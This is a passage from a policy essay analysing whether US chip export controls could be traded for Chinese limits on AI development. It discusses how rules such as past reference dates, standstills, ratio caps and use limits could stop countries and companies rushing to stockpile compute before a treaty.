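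These writers would accept a limit on both countries in exchange for easing the pressure. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls for democracies to have AI models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. It argues that such a lead would help safety talks and give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. But it proposes no mutual limit and doesn't name a control that the United States should relax in return for one. In its successful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic also has an argument for the lead that doesn't depend on a deal. It expects that when rivals are close, companies will release models without careful testing and governments will avoid regulating them.

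Others want the lead for its own sake. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who runs Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* calls for banning all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China so that America keeps an advantage.

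Amodei would use the lead differently, slowing American companies down while keeping the export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) explains the reasoning: if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. The controls would hold China back, which is part of what an agreement would do. Washington couldn't trade them away without losing the protection that made its own slowdown acceptable.

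### Would a bigger lead bring a deal closer?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and racing takes 20 from each side in spending and danger. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 30 from racing, or 60 between them. An agreement avoids the spending and danger and lets them divide the full 100. Together they gain 40 by agreeing, and if they share that gain equally, each ends up with 50.

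If the United States instead has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 70 from racing and China expects −10. The gain from agreeing is still 40, so splitting it equally leaves the United States with 90 and China with 10. The lead gets the United States better terms, but it doesn't give the two sides any more reason to agree. They would have more reason only if they expected racing to do more harm, for instance because both governments came to think AI was more dangerous.

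A large lead can even make an agreement harder to reach. At a 90% chance of winning, the United States would turn down an equal deal worth 50, because it expects 70 from racing. With these numbers, both sides would accept an equal deal only if the American chance of winning is between 30% and 70%.

China may refuse any agreement that gives it less than equality. alesziegler expects either a continuing race or a ceiling that is the same for both countries, since Chinese leaders remember the century when stronger foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China. If export controls succeed, the United States would give up more by accepting an equal ceiling. alesziegler suggests that nuclear treaties may have become possible only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and the Soviet Union did have more land-based missile launchers than the United States when it signed SALT I.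 Countries do sometimes accept less than equality. In 1922 Japan agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain's or America's, though in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

Chinese advisers may also distrust arms control itself. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." LawAI, a legal research group, argues in a commentary that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation can help both countries get powerful AI at around the same time.

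The argument for a lead is stronger if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose Americans put their chance of winning at 90% while Chinese leaders put China's at 60%. The Americans then want at least 70 and the Chinese at least 40, which adds up to more than the 100 there is to divide. A lead that nobody could dispute might lower the Chinese estimate, and a deal would become possible once that estimate fell to 50%. But the lead is easy to dispute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, predicts that China will hide both its weaknesses and its strengths, so each government could keep the estimate it prefers.

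### What the two governments have traded

Since the spring of 2025, the United States has repeatedly bargained with its technology controls, and it most wanted minerals in return. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and China processes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 China retaliated against the United States by requiring licences to export several of them. Ganglani (2026) writes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the shortages threatened to stop factories in America and Europe. Washington stopped sales of the H20 that month, and by late May it had also blocked sales of chip-design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals (Fortune, 2025).

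Negotiators settled much of this in London in June. China would license rare earths again, and the United States would lift its newest restrictions. Bessent told senators then that the United States was not trading chips for rare earths. A month later the government let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent also now called the H20 controls a negotiating chip.

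Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* accepts that the administration presented the reversal as a bargaining chip, but also sees it as an admission that Chinese pressure, through mineral licences and antitrust investigations, worked. That seems right, because the United States gave up a control partly to recover supplies that its companies had been buying easily in March.

The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In September BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and in October China announced much wider rare-earth controls. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. Trump also lowered tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans again and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The chip analyst Chris McGuire thought China gained more from this "freeze-for-freeze"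 because it could keep closing the technology gap, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

In other cases American companies paid. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China, in exchange for licences. On 8 December Trump offered the much better H200 on similar terms, for 25%. He said that Xi knew of the decision, but announced no Chinese concession. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the sale a concession that sets a bad precedent for future negotiations. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) says Washington got little in return for chips that China didn't want. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, called the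 sale "possibly decisive in the AI race" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The last two claims are hard to reconcile unless Beijing was making a serious mistake in not wanting the chips.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 probably had more to do with a domestic scandal than with bargaining, although BIS announced it three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Leaks had just linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Huang resigned. Rhodium Group describes the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which took over the lead from Lutnick's Commerce Department.

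Lutnick had wanted a softer approach, while Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, supported broader limits. According to a *New York Times* report in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026), supporters of a tough policy feared that Trump would reverse the new rule or bargain it away. There's no evidence that he offered to do either. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to lapse later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The Shenzhen talks ended without a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And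 Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

Even American imports of Chinese minerals have only partly recovered. Imports of the rare-earth compounds and metals that China restricted in April 2025 averaged 19.3 tonnes a month from China between November 2025 and September 2026, about 75% less than before the restrictions, according to a CSIS analysis cited by IANS. Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but the drop suggests that China kept much of its leverage while receiving concessions for relaxing the restrictions.

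### Can China build its way out?

Critics of the controls think the American lead will lose its value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already weakened it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points to the Chinese-made processor in Huawei's 2023 phone. Harithas adds that China doesn't need to match the American total, because it could pool enough chips for one developer to compete at the frontier.

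Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls didn't cause them. It cites an estimate close to McGuire's, in which Huawei's output falls to a tiny share of Nvidia's. Chinese factories still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines or make HBM in large quantities. Anthropic thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because developers need compute to discover them. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in September.

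A falling share of Nvidia's output can still be a growing number of chips, so the decline doesn't rule out the pooled cluster that Harithas describes. Harithas expects pooling to fail eventually too, because a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its controls and stopped selling the H200, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if Chinese chip production disappoints, or 5 if it goes very well. A Chinese leader who expected a ratio of 5 would have good reason to wait, and Washington would have good reason to bargain early, since it lost its lead in MIRVs before it traded them. But waiting until 2030 makes sense for China only if AI hasn't decided the contest between the two countries by then, and Anthropic expects transformative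 systems by 2028.

China's own policy also makes an offer of chips less persuasive. Beijing has asked companies to halt their H200 orders, which suggests that it values self-reliance more than the chips. Chinese companies evidently disagree, since they smuggle and rent chips that they can't buy. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". If this reading is right, a chip offer would appeal mostly to people who don't decide China's arms-control policy.

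### Who would let Washington trade the controls?

Chip controls have gained supporters who may refuse to trade them away, as the cruise missile did during SALT II. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to close the remote-access loophole. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on chip controls during Xi's September visit. Democrats won Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for strict enforcement from January.

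Lobbying could also end the controls before a negotiator gets anything in return for them. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China whether or not China limits its AI. According to Rhodium Group, reports allege that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS.

Trump has overruled supporters of the export controls several times, on the H20, the blacklist rule and the H200, so they cannot always block a trade. They may even help him get one, because China has more reason to make an offer if it expects Congress to tighten the controls otherwise. But they would no longer help if Congress wrote the controls into law and left the president nothing to offer.

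Congress could write this exchange into law by letting the president relax particular controls once inspectors had confirmed a limit on Chinese AI. It tried something similar in 1974, when it tied normal trade terms for the Soviet Union to freer emigration and let the president waive the condition. Moscow rejected the trade agreement rather than accept those terms.

### Chips that Washington can't take back

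Chip sales are harder to reverse than tariff cuts, because an H200 delivered to China will work for years. China could accept a limit, receive the chips and then leave the agreement with more compute than it started with. Under a freeze at current holdings, chips that the United States sold to win the agreement would also raise China's baseline.

Washington could reduce this risk by delivering chips in instalments as inspections went well, or by offering rented compute. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Trump sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies, which could cut them off if China broke its promises. The American lead would be smaller, peaking at 7 times China's compute in 2027 and falling to 5 or 3 times by 2030. Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead let China buy chips whose quality depends on what its own factories can make, keeping the American advantage roughly constant.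 Washington could then threaten to stop this continuing trade.

Goldstein and Salib's threat depends on continuing chip sales to China, because the United States can't throttle sales that it has already banned. With a complete ban in place, Washington could instead offer to lift it. The threat also works only if China still needs the chips when the United States restricts them, and Beijing is trying to end its dependence on them.

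### Has anyone offered chips for limits on AI?

Neither government has publicly offered to limit compute or otherwise restrict AI development in return for chips. In September 2026, Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress (2026). He took China's refusal as given, whereas the leverage argument assumes Washington could change it by offering the right terms.

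Chinese officials see the controls as proof of bad faith. When Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. The reply to the export-control specialist on the Effective Altruism Forum argued similarly that neither Biden nor Trump had imposed controls to get a pause, and that trust was scarcer than leverage.

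Supporters of the leverage argument can fairly reply that nobody has tried trading chips for a limit on AI. The United States asked for minerals, soybeans and a share of Nvidia's revenue, and got at least some of each. It never asked for such a limit, so China has never refused one. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Trump's taste for deals may create unexpected openings for cooperation on AI risk. Bessent negotiates with China on both trade and AI, which would make it easy to connect the two.

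The clearest sign that the lead was working as a bargaining chip would be an offer to limit AI that is explicitly tied to chip access. China might offer to admit inspectors to its largest data centres, or to accept a ceiling on training runs, if Washington licensed better chips or withdrew the remote-access rule. The United States might publish a list of the controls it would lift and the limits it wanted in return. The contact channel for AI incidents and Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models don't count, because they don't limit what anyone may build and neither government has tied them to chips.

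Officials could be discussing such a trade in private, as Cold War negotiators often did. Even a refusal from China would be informative if it came with a counteroffer, since China would then be negotiating over the terms.

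## Which rules take away the payoff from rushing?

A deal that traded chips for limits on AI would take months to negotiate, and the companies it affected would know about it for most of that time, so they could build up before the limits applied. Governments have faced the same problem with milk, tariffs and computer chips. They have found several ways to make rushing less worthwhile, though each leaves some reason to build early.

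### A reference date in the past

The most direct remedy is to measure each party at a past date. Rich countries accepted this in the Kigali Amendment, but China's later baseline gave its producers three years to raise their quotas.

The European Community took away the payoff from rushing when it capped milk deliveries in spring 1984 to stop paying for a glut of butter. Most countries got a limit equal to what their farmers had delivered in 1981 plus 1%, and farmers paid a heavy levy on anything above their quotas. The Community had been debating quotas since 1983, but farmers couldn't raise their country's limit by producing more during the debate, because it was based on 1981 deliveries. The levy mattered as much as the date, because without it farmers could still have profited from extra cows.

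Irish farmers had been expanding quickly, and Ireland's prime minister walked out of a summit over the milk quota scheme. Ireland and Italy then got 1983 as their reference year, which gave them larger quotas. Some farmers got no quota because they had taken Community payments to stop selling milk for five years and so had no deliveries to count. In 1988 the European Court of Justice ruled in favour of one of them, a Dutch farmer named Mulder, and the Community later had to pay compensation.

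An AI company could end up in Mulder's position if a government capped each developer's research compute at last year's level. A developer that had voluntarily slowed down would get a smaller allowance than one that had not, and companies that foresaw this would be less willing to hold back. An AI cap based on past use would therefore need an exception for restraint that a company had put on record.

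Governments would also have to stick to the date. In the worked example, a one-in-five chance that negotiators would relent was enough to bring the rush back. Governments would also need to deal with the excess chips. The US government can take private property for public use if it pays the owner, and Scher and colleagues suggest using that power to bring chips into monitored sites. Sealing the excess chips would cost less, but their owner could switch them on again if the agreement collapsed.

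### Counting chips that existed a year ago

A past baseline needs three kinds of record. Manufacturers know how many chips they made, designers such as Nvidia know how many they sold, and often only the owner knows how many it has installed. These numbers differ because chips sit in warehouses, break, change hands or are smuggled across borders.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then comparing them with what owners declare. Foreign inspectors could check a sample instead of reading every record. They expect that even secret government projects bought most of their chips from sellers that kept records. Their register would also list serial numbers where possible, which would help inspectors learn when a company bought a particular chip. Owners would have to keep counting broken chips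 as working until officials certified their destruction, so they couldn't report working chips as scrap.

A baseline would probably work well for big American cloud companies, but China's computing power is harder to measure. The lowest and highest estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 AI chips. If these were all 910Cs, the gap would equal about 360,000 H100s, or about six times the processing power Chinese firms gained in the rush for H20s. A baseline calculated from these estimates could easily miss a buildup as large as the H20 rush.

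Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that a wrong count in one year would also affect the balance long after someone corrects it, because chips work for several years. They think officials should decide in advance which mistake they would rather make and choose a stricter or looser limit accordingly.

Hidden chips are the worst problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by 2025. If Beijing declared them, it would raise its baseline but might expose the smuggling routes. If it kept them secret, it would have chips that no inspector was watching, and these would be more valuable under a limit than before it. A rule that confiscates excess chips would give owners another reason to hide them.

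A small number of hidden chips would be enough to matter. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could finish a training run at the treaty's ceiling in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in under four months. Sixteen would need two years, and the treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored.

Inspectors would start with the largest sites. They would find every cluster bigger than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Large sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. For smaller clusters, the authorities would rely more on whistleblowers, interviews with technicians, undercover operations against smugglers and payments to owners who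 came forward.

Most chips are in a few very big data centres, so inspectors could account for most of them within days. Finding the last clusters above 16 H100s would take two years. The treaty gives countries only 120 days to register all such clusters, so its drafters seem to expect some late registrations. It also forbids owners from splitting clusters to get below the threshold.

All of this would show how many chips a country has when inspectors arrive, but not how many it had a year earlier unless someone had already been keeping records.

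### Registration while the rules are still a draft

A government can start collecting those records before it has decided on a limit. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it wants to control, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The AI controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them through an online programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

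China's list of 23 AI technologies to control is still a proposal, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A company that rushes one of these transfers before the rules are final therefore leaves a record, and officials can respond without waiting for the full controls.

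The companies most likely to rush had about four months to act before the registration rule required anyone to register. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been holding closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to advanced models since June, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part.

From the day they announce talks on a chip limit, governments could require buyers to register every purchase above some size. They could then treat anything bought after that day as excess. Registration without such a rule might make the rush worse, because buyers who expected registered chips to count towards their allowance would hurry to register as many as possible, including chips they had ordered but might never receive.

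### A standstill during talks

When trade ministers opened the Uruguay Round of tariff talks at Punta del Este in September 1986, they promised not to raise new trade barriers that broke existing rules. They also promised not to take trade measures "in such a manner as to improve its negotiating positions". The second promise dealt directly with bargaining chips, because it covered measures that would otherwise be legal. Participants could report one another to a surveillance body, but there was no penalty for breaking the promises.

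The standstill pledge in the Uruguay Round of trade talks did not stop the United States from using tariffs as leverage. In October 1988 Washington put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect drug patents, while patent rules were on the agenda of the same round. Brazil's government agreed in 1990 to change its law, and the United States lifted the tariffs. The talks lasted until December 1993, which was a long time to expect countries to keep the pledge.

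International law offers a weaker protection that starts later. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The UN lawyers who drafted the convention wanted the duty to start when countries agreed to negotiate, but governments removed that part before adopting the text in 1969. The United States never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

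The duty can still have some effect. In December 1993 the European Union put a 4.9% tariff on gearboxes from an Opel factory in Austria, less than two weeks before an agreement prohibiting such tariffs took effect. A European court struck the tariff down in 1997, partly because the EU had already approved the agreement. It also found that officials had deliberately backdated the issue of the official journal that published the tariff.

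An AI company could buy 100,000 extra chips after its government signed a freeze without clearly breaching Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the freeze could still take effect at the higher level. Negotiators would therefore have to write their own standstill rule. The rule would need a numerical limit, such as each country's average monthly purchases over the past year, because "no change" is unclear in a market that doubles every year. Governments would also have to make the rule binding on companies, because companies buy the chips.

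China would probably insist that new export controls count as a breach. The United States might find that hard to accept, but in 2025 it suspended an extension of its trade blacklist in return for a pause in Chinese mineral controls. A standstill on chip purchases would preserve the American lead while it lasted, so the United States might not hurry to finish the talks.

### A limit with no announcement window

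If a limit takes effect when people first hear of it, nobody has time to rush. American law makes this easy for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before enforcing a rule. BIS relied on the exemption in January 2026, when its rule on Nvidia's H200 chip took effect on publication.

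A letter to a single company can be even faster. BIS tells the company that a particular product now needs a licence, and the company has to stop shipping it. This worked in August 2022 because Nvidia and AMD sold nearly all the chips that BIS wanted to stop. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS usually has to follow it with a general rule before other companies take over the trade.

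BIS often lets goods already in transit complete their journey, which seems fair to shippers, but a broad exemption leaves time to stockpile. Exempting only goods already on board a plane lets through a few days' trade. The 2020 rule on Huawei exempted orders already in production, which gave the company months to stock up on processors.

Buyers learn over time to expect sudden rules, as Chinese companies did before the H20 ban. Leaks also warn them, as happened with the remote-access rule. Each sudden rule may shorten one rush but lead buyers to keep larger stocks permanently.

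Governments could limit the supply of new chips before an AI cap by writing to TSMC and the three main memory makers, telling them not to fill orders above the normal rate. To stop large training runs, they would have to write to perhaps a dozen developers. The American government might struggle to defend those letters in court, because export law does not clearly let it control what a company trains in the United States. It should also be wary of exempting runs already under way, since developers would start as many as they could at the first rumour of a halt. Developers need such an exemption less than shippers with chips already in transit, because they can save a half-finished run and resume it later.

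### A fixed number or a ratio

Under a cap at a fixed number, late purchases don't raise a country's limit. A ratio cap has a similar effect on competition between two countries, because neither can increase its share by building more. Both can keep building, though, as long as they maintain the ratio. The Washington naval treaty prevented this by fixing tonnages as well. But it limited only the size and guns of each cruiser, and the navies were soon competing to build 10,000-ton cruisers instead of battleships.

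The January 2026 rule on the H200 requires an exporter to show that the processing power it ships to China and Macau in a given product will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in that product since launch. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers. China could therefore buy up to 850,000, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 including AMD's comparable chip. Chinese companies could not raise this allowance by ordering early, because it depends on what Americans have bought.

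However, Nvidia can raise its allowance for China. Every two H200s it sells to American customers allow it to sell one more to China, so it could discount these older chips at home to sell more there. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, projects that ordinary American demand will at first add 150,000 chips to the allowance each quarter, which implies about 300,000 more sales to American customers. The growth should then level off as those customers switch to newer chips.

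The ratio also applies to each product separately, and older chips have their own allowances. CNAS estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the government licenses every eligible chip. A future rule could add newer chips. According to *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the same formula might let China buy 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s in 2027. That would raise the computing power China installs that year by over 1,000%, compared with relying on its own chips.

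Several other safeguards depend on promises that officials can't easily check. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks an honest reading of this requirement would block most sales, since chips and memory are scarce everywhere. But IAPS points out that BIS can't see the factories' order books. BIS would therefore struggle to prove a certificate false.

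Officials also have wide discretion. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The administration can rewrite the rule at any time.

A limit on the ratio of American to Chinese total compute would cover all chip products together. Phillips-Robins and Tan would let China buy chips so long as the United States kept roughly 8 or 9 times as much compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1. Both proposals need a good estimate of Chinese compute, and both would reward China for hiding some of it. If American analysts missed 100,000 chips, the ratio would look higher and more sales would go through.

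### A government that restrains its own buyers

The American allowance had little effect, because Beijing held its companies back. In January 2026 it asked some of them to halt H200 orders while it decided whether to allow the chips, partly to keep them from rushing to stockpile before the decision, as RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* reports. It published no formal ban, but customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies not to buy them "unless necessary", according to CNAS.

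Chinese companies had placed large orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, but Nvidia's finance chief said in May that the chip had yet to earn any revenue in China. Kessler told Congress in July that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Beijing began to relent. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies could apply for some if they explained how many they needed and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, though Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000.

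This is good evidence that a government can stop its companies from stockpiling if it wants to. Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and also cited security risks. It did not discourage companies from buying Huawei's chips, and it eased the restraint when companies ran short of computing power. It would have much less reason to stop them from buying chips that counted towards a national baseline.

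The restraint also moved some demand elsewhere. Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland and told them they could ship to Hong Kong, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Companies could also rent chips abroad until November.

Before an AI cap, both governments would have to restrain their buyers at the same time, and each would want proof that the other was doing so. Washington could check China's imports against Nvidia's accounts but would have trouble counting Huawei's deliveries. Beijing could follow American purchases fairly well through companies' financial reports. The American government cannot count on companies to obey a quiet order to stop buying, so it would probably need a law or a deal with the suppliers.

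### Limits on what chips may do

A limit on what people do with chips doesn't give a larger allowance to those who own more of them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a partial example, because it restricts whom a data centre may serve and left Chinese companies little to stockpile.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on limits of this kind. Countries could keep all their chips and use them to run existing models, as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was training new ones above the ceiling. A company might still rush to finish a large model. The treaty partly deals with this by setting a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models, on any further training of an older model. A developer that rushed could keep using its model but could not improve it much. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models that, as of mid-2025,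 had already used more computation than the treaty would allow.

Inspectors would need to see what chips were doing, and current chips are not built to allow that. The drafters would begin with inspectors stationed at data centres. They think secure monitoring built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. If officials already knew where existing chips were, adapting them might take a further year or two.

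Extra chips would also still help a country that planned to break the agreement, because they would shorten the time it needed to catch up or pull ahead. Under the draft treaty, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. A government that expected others to enforce this would have little reason to hoard chips for a breakout. But the drafters concede that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

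### Surprise and consent

The rules that work best against a rush are the hardest to negotiate, because a government can't surprise the countries whose signatures it needs the way it can surprise its own companies. Those countries will learn the reference date as soon as someone proposes it, and they will object if it hurts them.

A backdated baseline favours whoever led on the baseline date. China would have little reason to sign a freeze that made the present American lead in compute permanent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. A deal that let China catch up would be unacceptable in Washington. Friedman adds that better verification can't help if the two sides disagree about who should end up ahead, and that each would still have to trust the other's first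 declaration of its compute.

But a later date might not suit China either. Under Rhodium Group's projections for 2027, strict American controls would preserve the American lead, so China would gain nothing by waiting. Looser controls would shrink the lead, and Chinese negotiators would then want the latest date they could get. The two governments will therefore find it easiest to agree on a past date if neither expects the ratio to change much.

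Past agreements won countries' consent by granting them exceptions. Ireland got a later reference year for milk and China got a later one for refrigerants, and both exceptions rewarded growth. An AI agreement could instead give the weaker side a larger fixed allowance. That would reduce the United States' lead, but it would not reward China for buying chips during the talks.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in which the United States and China first track chips and make limited declarations. The two countries would then exchange confidential yearly reports on the locations and capacities of data centres and notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. The early stages would produce the records needed to set a baseline from a past date, but they would also give everyone years of warning. That warning would be dangerous before a freeze on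 holdings. It matters less under a limit on training, because extra chips don't increase a country's allowance.

Countries can also agree in advance to accept sudden changes. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the training ceiling immediately if delay would be dangerous. Developers could not rush to beat a reduction announced on the day it took effect. Any such change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, and this veto makes the arrangement easier to accept than an inspector with unlimited powers.

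The first limit would still need some surprise. The two leaders could privately agree on a reference date and announce it together. Purchases after that date would earn no allowance. Few officials would need to know beforehand, but chip suppliers would have to be ready to enforce it within days.

The table compares how each rule affects the three motives for building early.

| Rule | Raising a baseline | Building a bargaining chip | Stockpiling before a cut-off |
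|---|---|---|---|
| Past reference date, with the excess given up | Removes the motive if records are good and nobody expects an exception | Weakens it, since the other side can ignore new chips | Little effect on a firm that fears losing its supplier |
| Interim registration | May strengthen it unless officials exclude late purchases | Little effect; may make the programme more visible | Little effect, but officials can see it happening |
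| Standstill during talks | Removes it if governments bind their companies | Targets it directly, but is hard to enforce | Removes it only for purchases the standstill covers |
| No announcement window | Removes it if nothing leaks | No effect before the limit, when the bargaining happens | Stops a late rush but encourages permanent stocks |
| Fixed number or ratio | Removes it once the parties have settled the figure | Leaves it, because the parties bargain over the figure | Little effect unless the rule also secures supply |
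| Buyer's government restrains its firms | Works only if the government does not want a larger baseline itself | Works only if the government does not want the leverage | Strong effect, as with the H200, though firms may rent or smuggle |
| Limits on use | Removes it for chips | Weakens it, but extra chips still help a country that breaks the deal | Shifts it towards finished models and stored data |
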